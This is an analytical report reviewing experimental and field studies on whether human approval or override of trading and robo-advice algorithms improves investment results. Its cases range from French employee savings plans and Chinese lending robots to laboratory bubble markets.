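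In this experiment, people relied more on the algorithm because they learned how poor their own forecasts were. But the algorithm's accuracy never changed, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped using it if it had become less accurate.

*Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (Bizer and Filiz, 2024) found that when a decision could lead to a loss, people were less willing to use an algorithm that was demonstrably better than a human expert. Most trades can lose money, so experiments in which participants can only earn a bonus may overstate how readily traders would follow a program.

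*Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes an online simulation run by the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian market regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. People decided how to invest a hypothetical $20,000, and each received a suggestion that supposedly came from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human adviser using an AI tool. Some suggestions were sound and others were not.

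People followed the blended advice most closely, but the law firm McCarthy Tétrault reports that the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would not have shown that human involvement improves investors' decisions, because an adviser's name could make people trust and follow unsound suggestions more, as well as sound ones. The investors had no control over the AI tool themselves, so the blended advice tested only whether another person's involvement reassured them.

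Surveys can't separate these effects either. For *In AI We Trust* (2019), Ashoori and Weisz had 320 people rate written descriptions of decisions about meal plans and prison sentences. An AI made some of the decisions, and a person with AI advice made the others. The effect of having a person decide depended on who had trained the AI and whether its confidence was visible. But participants never saw an AI perform, so their ratings could not depend on how well it worked.

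### Reasons that have nothing to do with quality

People may value control for its own sake. Dietvorst and colleagues found that being allowed to change a forecast by 2 percentiles was almost as attractive as being allowed to change it by 10, and concluded that people want some control but not necessarily more. Clicking an approval button might satisfy the same wish, even if the operator has no time to read the proposal.

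The desire for control can conflict with the desire for profit. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) quotes the researcher Schaap saying that people prefer whichever method gives them "the greatest yields or the most control". An investor might therefore accept a slightly lower return in exchange for the final say. That is reasonable if the investor knows the cost, but having the final say is not evidence that returns will be better.

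Sharing blame is another possible reason to rely on an algorithm. Suppose a trader loses 10 points of reputation when a trade based on their own idea fails, but only 5 when a program proposed it. If the trader's own idea has a 60% chance of success, its expected loss is 4 points. A program's proposal with a 55% chance of success has an expected loss of 2.25 points. A trader who cares only about blame will therefore prefer the proposal even though it is more likely to fail, and would prefer any proposal with more than a 20% chance of success.

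The adjustment experiments did not test this, so it is only an illustration. Their participants could lose a bonus but had no manager or client to blame them. On a real trading desk, choosing from a list might also increase the operator's share of the blame, because the operator picked the losing option from the alternatives the program offered. An approval button could therefore make operators more comfortable with the program or more nervous about it, depending on how the firm treats losses.

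Concern for reputation can also make people reject a good algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which workers who want to appear skilled override an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Suppose half of a firm's traders are skilled, and that skilled traders override 30% of proposals while unskilled ones override 10%. A manager who sees only that a trader overrode a proposal should conclude there is a 75% chance the trader is skilled. This gives unskilled traders a reason to override more often, even when they expect the algorithm to be right.

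The model also predicts that people will override an algorithm more when its forecasts are less certain. The workers in the model still override it too often, including when their own information is worse, so their distrust is less well placed than it may look to an outsider. A desk could try to discourage this by judging traders on whether their overrides made money over many trades, so that rejecting a proposal would not in itself make a trader look skilled.

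## What human control does to trading results

To measure how human control affects trading results, a study has to compare people who can overrule a program with the same program trading alone. Studies of real accounts can usually compare only people who use a program with people who don't, because the program never traded alone in those accounts.

### The cost of letting savers decide

The most detailed evidence from real accounts comes from France. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied a robo-adviser (an automated investment adviser) that a large asset manager added to its employee savings plans in August 2017. The robo-adviser asks savers about their attitude to risk, financial knowledge and plans, then proposes a mix of the funds their employer offers. If the saver accepts, it makes the change. It later emails the saver whenever the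 portfolio drifts too far from the agreed mix, but it trades again only after the saver logs in and accepts, which puts it at level 5 of the automation scale.

By November 2018, about 647,000 employees had access to the service. Some 190,000 had signed an agreement to begin the process, but only 14,635 had subscribed. Bianchi and Brière followed nearly all the subscribers until June 2021. They compared them mainly with a random sample of about 19,000 "robo-curious" employees, who had begun the process but not subscribed. These employees had shown the same initial interest, so they probably resemble subscribers more closely than the average employee does.

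Subscribers received an alert in 8.6% of months, or about once a year. The researchers knew the robot's rules, so they could work out when it would have alerted the robo-curious too. In those months, subscribers were 29 percentage points more likely than the robo-curious to rebalance their portfolios. When an alert was due, a portfolio's equity share was on average 6.2 points from its target, and subscribers closed this gap by about 4 points more than the robo-curious did. Robo-curious people who rebalanced in those months tended to move away from their targets, perhaps because they were buying funds that had recently risen.

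After subscribing, savers earned about 2.6 percentage points a year more than the comparison group, net of fund fees. The gain is surprisingly large, since the average return was 3% and subscribers raised their share of equities by only 3 points. Even if equities had beaten the other funds by 10 points a year, that increase would have added only 0.3 points to the return.

About half of the gain seems to have come from better rebalancing. Bianchi and Brière estimated this by comparing subscribers with 1,295 robo-curious people whose portfolios had already been close to the robot's proposal. The difference in returns was 1.2 points a year. Gains from rebalancing depend on how markets happen to move, however. When the researchers assumed that each fund's expected return stayed constant, they estimated that subscribers' expected returns rose by only 0.5 to 1 point.

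The article also simulates what subscribers would have earned if the robot had rebalanced automatically after every alert. Its introduction says that leaving the decision to savers cost them about 0.025 percentage points a year, while a later section gives 0.054. The cumulative returns fit the higher figure better. From September 2017 to June 2021, subscribers earned 12.61% and would have earned 12.85% with automatic rebalancing, a difference of about 0.06 points a year. On savings of €10,000, either figure is only a few euros a year.

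The cost was this low even though savers rebalanced after only 44% of alerts, because ignoring an alert usually does little harm. If equities beat the other funds by 5 points a year, a portfolio with 6.2 points too little in equities loses 0.31 points a year for as long as the gap lasts. If such a gap exists in 8.6% of months, the average loss is about 0.03 points a year. When equities do worse than the other funds, a saver who ignores an alert to buy them earns more than one who follows it.

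Some savers gained or lost much more from control. Automatic rebalancing would have earned at least 4.1 percentage points a year more for the 1% who lost the most from control, and at least 8.7 points a year less for the 1% who gained the most. Age, sex and wealth explained little of this variation, and some of it was probably luck.

Savers followed the robot's advice less often when markets were falling. They rebalanced after 22.5% of alerts in late 2018 and in February and March 2020, compared with 48% at other times. In Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi says that the robot's educational benefits may be fragile in falling markets, "when disciplined rebalancing matters most". Share prices recovered quickly after both falls, so savers who ignored advice to buy missed part of the recovery. In a long slump, ignoring that advice would have protected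 them for a while.

The robot may not have caused the whole difference in returns, because subscribing was voluntary and people who subscribe may already be planning to look after their savings better. Bianchi and Brière found similar results with other comparison groups, and subscribers' behaviour was not already diverging from that of the robo-curious before they joined. The evidence on alerts is stronger, because it concerns what people did when an alert arrived rather than what changed when they subscribed. But people who sign up for advice are probably more willing to follow it.

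Brière works for the asset manager Amundi, whose savings plans supplied the data. The authors declare no material interest in the research. An independent agency confirmed that their results could be reproduced from the data, which makes calculation errors less likely but doesn't show whether subscribers and the robo-curious were similar enough to compare.

The low cost of control also applies only to people who chose this service. The asset manager did not offer a fully automatic version, so nobody knows whether more or fewer people would have subscribed to one. If having the final say attracts savers who would otherwise have no adviser, as the experiments on algorithm aversion suggest, it could be worth far more than 0.05 points a year. Bianchi also argues that making the decisions teaches people about investing, but the study did not measure what savers learned.

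### Trading more and switching the program off

The French savers paid no fee to rebalance and rarely had to make a decision. Investors who own individual shares can trade much more often, and a tool that makes trading easier may tempt them to. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a tool that an Indian brokerage firm offered its customers. It builds a portfolio around the shares an investor already owns, using past prices to look for the best balance of risk and return. The investor can authorise all the resulting trades with one click.

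The effect depended on how many stocks investors owned before using the tool. In the working-paper version, D'Acunto and colleagues (2018) report that investors with fewer than five stocks became more diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Investors with more than ten stocks traded more after using the tool, but their average performance did not change.

The mathematics of diversification helps to explain this. If *n* stocks have the same volatility *σ*, any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, and the investor puts the same amount into each, the volatility of the portfolio is

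*σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)*

If each stock has a volatility of 30% and the correlation between any two is 0.3, a portfolio of three stocks has a volatility of 21.9%. Holding ten stocks reduces this to 18.2%, but holding twenty reduces it only to 17.4%. An investor with three stocks therefore has much more to gain from the tool than one with ten.

The tool also weakened, but did not eliminate, some habits that can hurt investors, such as being quicker to sell shares that have risen than shares that have fallen. D'Acunto and colleagues point out that investors who must authorise every trade keep complete control, which may make them more willing to use an algorithm but may also lead them to trade too much.

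To check whether the tool caused these changes, the researchers used a campaign in which the broker's advisers promoted it by telephone. They compared clients who used the tool during the call with clients the advisers called the same day but couldn't reach. This is better than comparing users with everyone else, but the users had still agreed to try the tool, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. No investor had the tool trade automatically, so the study measures the value of the tool and its one-click trading together and can't isolate the value of the investor's approval.

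In *Human–Robot Interaction*, Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied 4,374 people who lent money to individual borrowers through a Chinese website between January 2015 and June 2016. From April 2015, lenders could let a robot choose loans for them. The robot estimated each borrower's risk of default and picked loans to suit the lender's attitude to risk. Lenders did not approve each loan, but they could switch the robot off at any time and choose loans themselves.

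Lenders gave the robot a smaller share of their bids in the month after more of its loans defaulted. They reacted to the number of defaults but not to the robot's average return, and defaults from two months earlier had no significant effect. Some defaults are normal even in a good portfolio. If a robot picks 100 independent loans that each have a 5% chance of defaulting, the number of defaults will usually be between one and nine. A lender who switches the robot off after eight defaults and on again after two may be reacting only to chance.

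Lenders whose use of the robot varied more earned lower returns. The estimated effect was small. A 10% increase in this variation cost the average lender about 235 yuan a year, on investments of more than 350,000 yuan. Ge and colleagues conclude that it seems better to leave the investing to the algorithm.

There is reason to doubt this conclusion. Lenders changed how much they used the robot because loans had defaulted, and defaults reduce returns, so frequent changes and low returns would occur together even if the changes did no harm. The researchers compared lenders who were similar in age, experience and the kinds of loans they made, but this does not remove the problem.

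The robot may also have chosen worse loans than the lenders did. In the same calculations, lenders who let it place a larger share of their bids earned less, after adjusting for the interest rates and lengths of their loans. If the robot did choose worse loans, lenders who switched it off for good were right to do so, even if switching it on and off after every bad month was a mistake.

### Robots in laboratory markets

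Researchers can vary people's control over a program more cleanly in a laboratory. For *Humans in charge of trading robots* (2024), Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues had 137 students in Australia trade a share for 15 periods, usually in groups of eight. At the end of each period, the share paid a random dividend that averaged 50 cents in the experiment's currency. It was worthless after the last period, so its true value started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents each period. Although traders know this, prices in such markets usually rise far above the true value and then crash.

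In most sessions, participants could launch simple trading robots while still trading by hand. They chose the price at which a robot would buy or sell, and whether it would post offers or wait for an attractive offer from someone else. The treatments differed in how much control participants had over a running robot.

| Treatment | Sessions | Control over the robots | Average mispricing |
|---|---|---|---|
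| Manual | 4 | No robots | 179 cents |
| No commitment | 7 | Start, stop and replace them at any time | 172 cents |
| Commitment | 3 | No stopping until the period ends | 209 cents |
| Penalty | 3 | No stopping, and a fine for not starting one in time | 161 cents |

Mispricing, the distance between the trading price and the true value in either direction, did not differ by a statistically significant amount between treatments. The researchers had expected robots to reduce it, especially when people couldn't stop them, because choosing a robot would force people to think ahead. But prices followed the usual pattern with or without robots. They started too low, passed the true value in about the fifth period and were furthest above it around the tenth.

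The robots did not estimate the share's value themselves. In the tenth period its true value was $3, but someone who expected to resell it at a higher price could set a robot to buy at $6, which would help keep the price up.

Robots also made early trading more expensive. Until about the tenth period, the bid–ask spread, the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller will accept, was significantly wider in the sessions with robots. Prices in these sessions also jumped and fell suddenly many times in the first period, when people were launching robots and quickly replacing them. In one session, participants started 35 robots in the first period, although only five were active at a time.

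However, robots that people could stop did not clearly cause more crashes. When the researchers adjusted for the period, only the penalty treatment had significantly more sudden price movements than manual trading. That treatment had only three sessions, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that forcing people to use a robot is riskier than making one available.

The odds that a trade was part of a crash were about 65% lower when at least one side had placed its order by hand. People may have steadied the market by trading against a sudden fall. They may also have been too slow to trade during one, which would produce the same figure without preventing any crashes.

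Robots could not raise average earnings in this market, because dividends fixed the total and one trader's extra profit was another's loss. Robot use on its own did not correlate with earnings. But when the researchers considered several kinds of use together, people who launched more robots earned more, while people who left a larger share of their orders to robots earned less. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues conclude that robots raised earnings only for people who also traded by hand. They also suggest that the same skill may help people choose good robots and trade well themselves. If so, combining robots with manual trading would not help a less skilled trader.

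People who had used a robot in one period were much more likely to use one in the next, whether or not they had made a profit. They could stop using robots at any time in the no-commitment sessions, and between periods in the others, but their results did not seem to affect whether they did.

### Robots that can't make a losing trade

A related experiment had much better results with a different kind of robot. In *For Better or For Worse* (Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues, 2022), 72 people traded online for ten rounds. They began each round with different amounts of the asset they could trade, and everyone could reduce their risk by moving towards the average amount. The researchers knew exactly what each unit was worth to each person, so they could calculate how much of the possible gain from trading people achieved.

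In the first two rounds with robots, another unit was worth

*1.16 − 0.004 × the number already held*

to each participant. Someone with 5 units valued another at 1.14, while someone with 225 valued one at 0.26. They could both gain from trading until each had 115 units and valued another at 0.70.

The robots repeated this calculation after every trade and never made a trade that left their owner worse off. Owners chose whether the robot would post prices or accept other people's, and how large a margin it would require. Owners couldn't stop the robot before the end of the round, but they could trade by hand while it ran.

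Participants achieved 55.6% of the possible gains from trading in the rounds without robots and 84.1% when robots were available. The least successful third of manual traders improved most, from 5% to 74% of the gain available to each person. The most successful third fell from 108% to 98%. They had exceeded 100% by taking gains that would otherwise have gone to weaker traders, and robots made this harder.

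Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the two manual rounds always came first. People may also have speculated less when robots were available. Total trading was about the same with and without robots, but in the manual rounds more people both bought and sold the asset, and final holdings were more unequal.

Owners could also reduce the total gain through the spread they set, which is the gap between their robot's buying and selling prices. A wide spread earns its owner more on each trade but prevents other trades that would have benefited both sides. The experiment allowed spreads from 0.02 to 0.50. Suppose two people with 5 and 225 units leave all their trading to robots. If both set a spread of 0.10, the robots stop trading when the owners' valuations are 0.10 apart, and 1% of the possible gain is lost. If both choose 0.50, trading stops much earlier and 32% is lost.

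Both experiments used the same trading platform and let people trade by hand alongside their robots. The main difference was the information the robots used. In the bubble market, they used their owners' guesses about the price. In the later experiment, they used the exact amount their owners would gain from each trade, which is information no real trading program can have.

### Changing a good offer

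People can also make a good program's results worse by changing what it proposes. Zhu and colleagues use this "human filter" to explain why groups in the bargaining game with coloured chips gained significantly more only when they could delegate moves to the AI. More players, however, preferred to receive recommendations.

Groups that played without AI achieved 53.7% of the highest possible gain. Being able to delegate added 8.4 percentage points, while recommendations added only 0.6. The evidence for the gain from delegation has two weaknesses. The gain was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033), but not after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign players to play with or without AI.

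Players who received recommendations used the AI for 55% of their offers. They sent 71% of the offers it recommended unchanged. When they changed an offer, they made the trade smaller 49% of the time and larger 37%. Among players who drafted their own offers and then received comments from the AI, only 30.5% changed an offer afterwards.

But this filtering can't explain most of the difference between recommendations and delegation. In games with recommendations, other players accepted 158 offers made with the AI's help, with an average joint gain of 3.20. In games with delegation, they accepted 160 such offers, with an average gain of 3.29. The larger difference was in the offers that players made without help, where the average gain was 2.68 in games with recommendations and 3.11 in games with delegation.

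Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegating AI's offers improved trading for everyone, including people who didn't use it, but they acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand in those games. The AI also took about 10.6 seconds to respond, and players had only 60 seconds for each turn, which left them less time to read and edit a recommendation. A trader with an hour to review a daily bid would not have this problem.

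### Why the results differ

Human control is worth more the worse the program is compared with the person. In the experiment with robots that couldn't make a losing trade, most people benefited from letting the robot do more. In the bubble market, the robots were only as good as the prices people gave them. The Chinese lending robot may have been worse than the lenders it served. In the wildfire game, people slightly outperformed the program when they could choose only among moves it rated highly, which let them correct small errors but kept them from making large ones. A trading desk therefore has to find out how good its program is before it can tell whether its operators should have more control.

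Operators can also improve results when they have information that the program lacks. The French savers and the chip players probably had little such information. A power trader who reads a public notice about a broken cable has some, if the program's forecast doesn't yet account for the break.

Suppose such information reaches a trader on 5 days out of 100, and acting on it gains €2,000 each time. On another 20 days, the trader overrides the program on a hunch and loses €200 on average. Control is then worth €10,000 − €4,000 = €6,000. If the information arrives on only one day and the number of hunches stays the same, control loses €2,000. A desk could keep more of the benefit by asking traders, before they override the program, to state what information they have that it lacks.

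More frequent decisions give people more opportunities to react to chance. If a needless change costs 0.1% of a portfolio, an investor who makes one every week loses about 5% a year. The French savers received roughly one alert a year and paid nothing to rebalance, so poor decisions could do little damage. The Chinese lenders received new results every month and could switch the robot off at any time.

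The bubble experiment gives little reason to expect that frequent decisions would also help people learn when to trust a program, since recent profits did not predict whether people used a robot again. The lenders did respond to results, but they paid attention to the latest defaults instead of the average return, which is a better guide to how good the robot is.

Market stress can make human control more valuable or more costly. A program trained on calm markets may fail in a crisis, and an operator who recognises this can prevent a large loss. But fear may also make operators hold back. The French savers acted on less than half as many alerts in falling markets as at other times. The two falls in the study were too short to show whether this caution would have helped in a longer crisis.

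Battery traders who use Ascend Analytics' software can profit from stepping in before a price spike on a winter morning, but stepping in during winter storm Fern cost some of them money. A trader can know that conditions are unusual and still be wrong about which way prices will move.

### Overrides by professional traders

No published study seems to record professional traders' overrides and compare the results with what the program would have earned. Professionals might use their control better than students or savers because they know the market and have more practice, but they might also override more often to protect their reputations. The existing evidence is too indirect to show which effect is larger.

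The closest evidence on professionals comes from the New York Stock Exchange, which closed its trading floor for part of the Covid-19 pandemic. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, cited by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, compared that period with normal times and concluded that manual trading contributes significantly to the quality of prices. This suggests that people can be useful in a market full of algorithms. But the floor traders were making their own trades, so the closure did not test whether people are good at approving or rejecting a program's proposals.

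Experience doesn't protect traders from every mistake, and professionals have also produced bubbles in laboratory markets like the one with the declining share. The quantitative trader E.P. Chan, whom Asparouhova and colleagues quote, writes that it is "seldom a good idea to manually override a model", however dangerous the market looks. This is one practitioner's opinion about people who built or chose their model and presumably had good reasons to trust it.

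People sometimes use comparisons between hedge funds as evidence about human judgement. In *Man vs. Machine*, Harvey and colleagues compared the performance from 1996 to 2014 of systematic funds, which trade by fixed rules, and discretionary funds, whose managers choose the trades. After adjusting for risk, they found no good reason for investors to avoid systematic funds.

Comparing the returns of discretionary and systematic funds gives little evidence about the value of an approval step. Managers of discretionary funds often use computer models, and people design the rules of systematic funds and decide when to change them. The two groups also differ in what they trade, how much they charge and what kind of staff they hire, and any of these could explain a difference in returns. A fund's returns also don't show which trades its managers overrode or what those trades would have earned.

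Ascend's Michael Huisenga estimates that human input adds 5–10% to a battery's performance. This is also weak evidence, because it comes from the seller and lacks a comparison with batteries that run without human help. The estimate combines several kinds of work, so most of the benefit may come from setting the software's parameters before trading begins, while overriding its bids could add little or even lose money.

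Ascend could test the overrides separately by saving the software's original bids and calculating what they would have earned. Each comparison would have to cover at least a whole day, because an override that makes money by selling power at 6 a.m. may leave the battery with none to sell at a higher price at 7.
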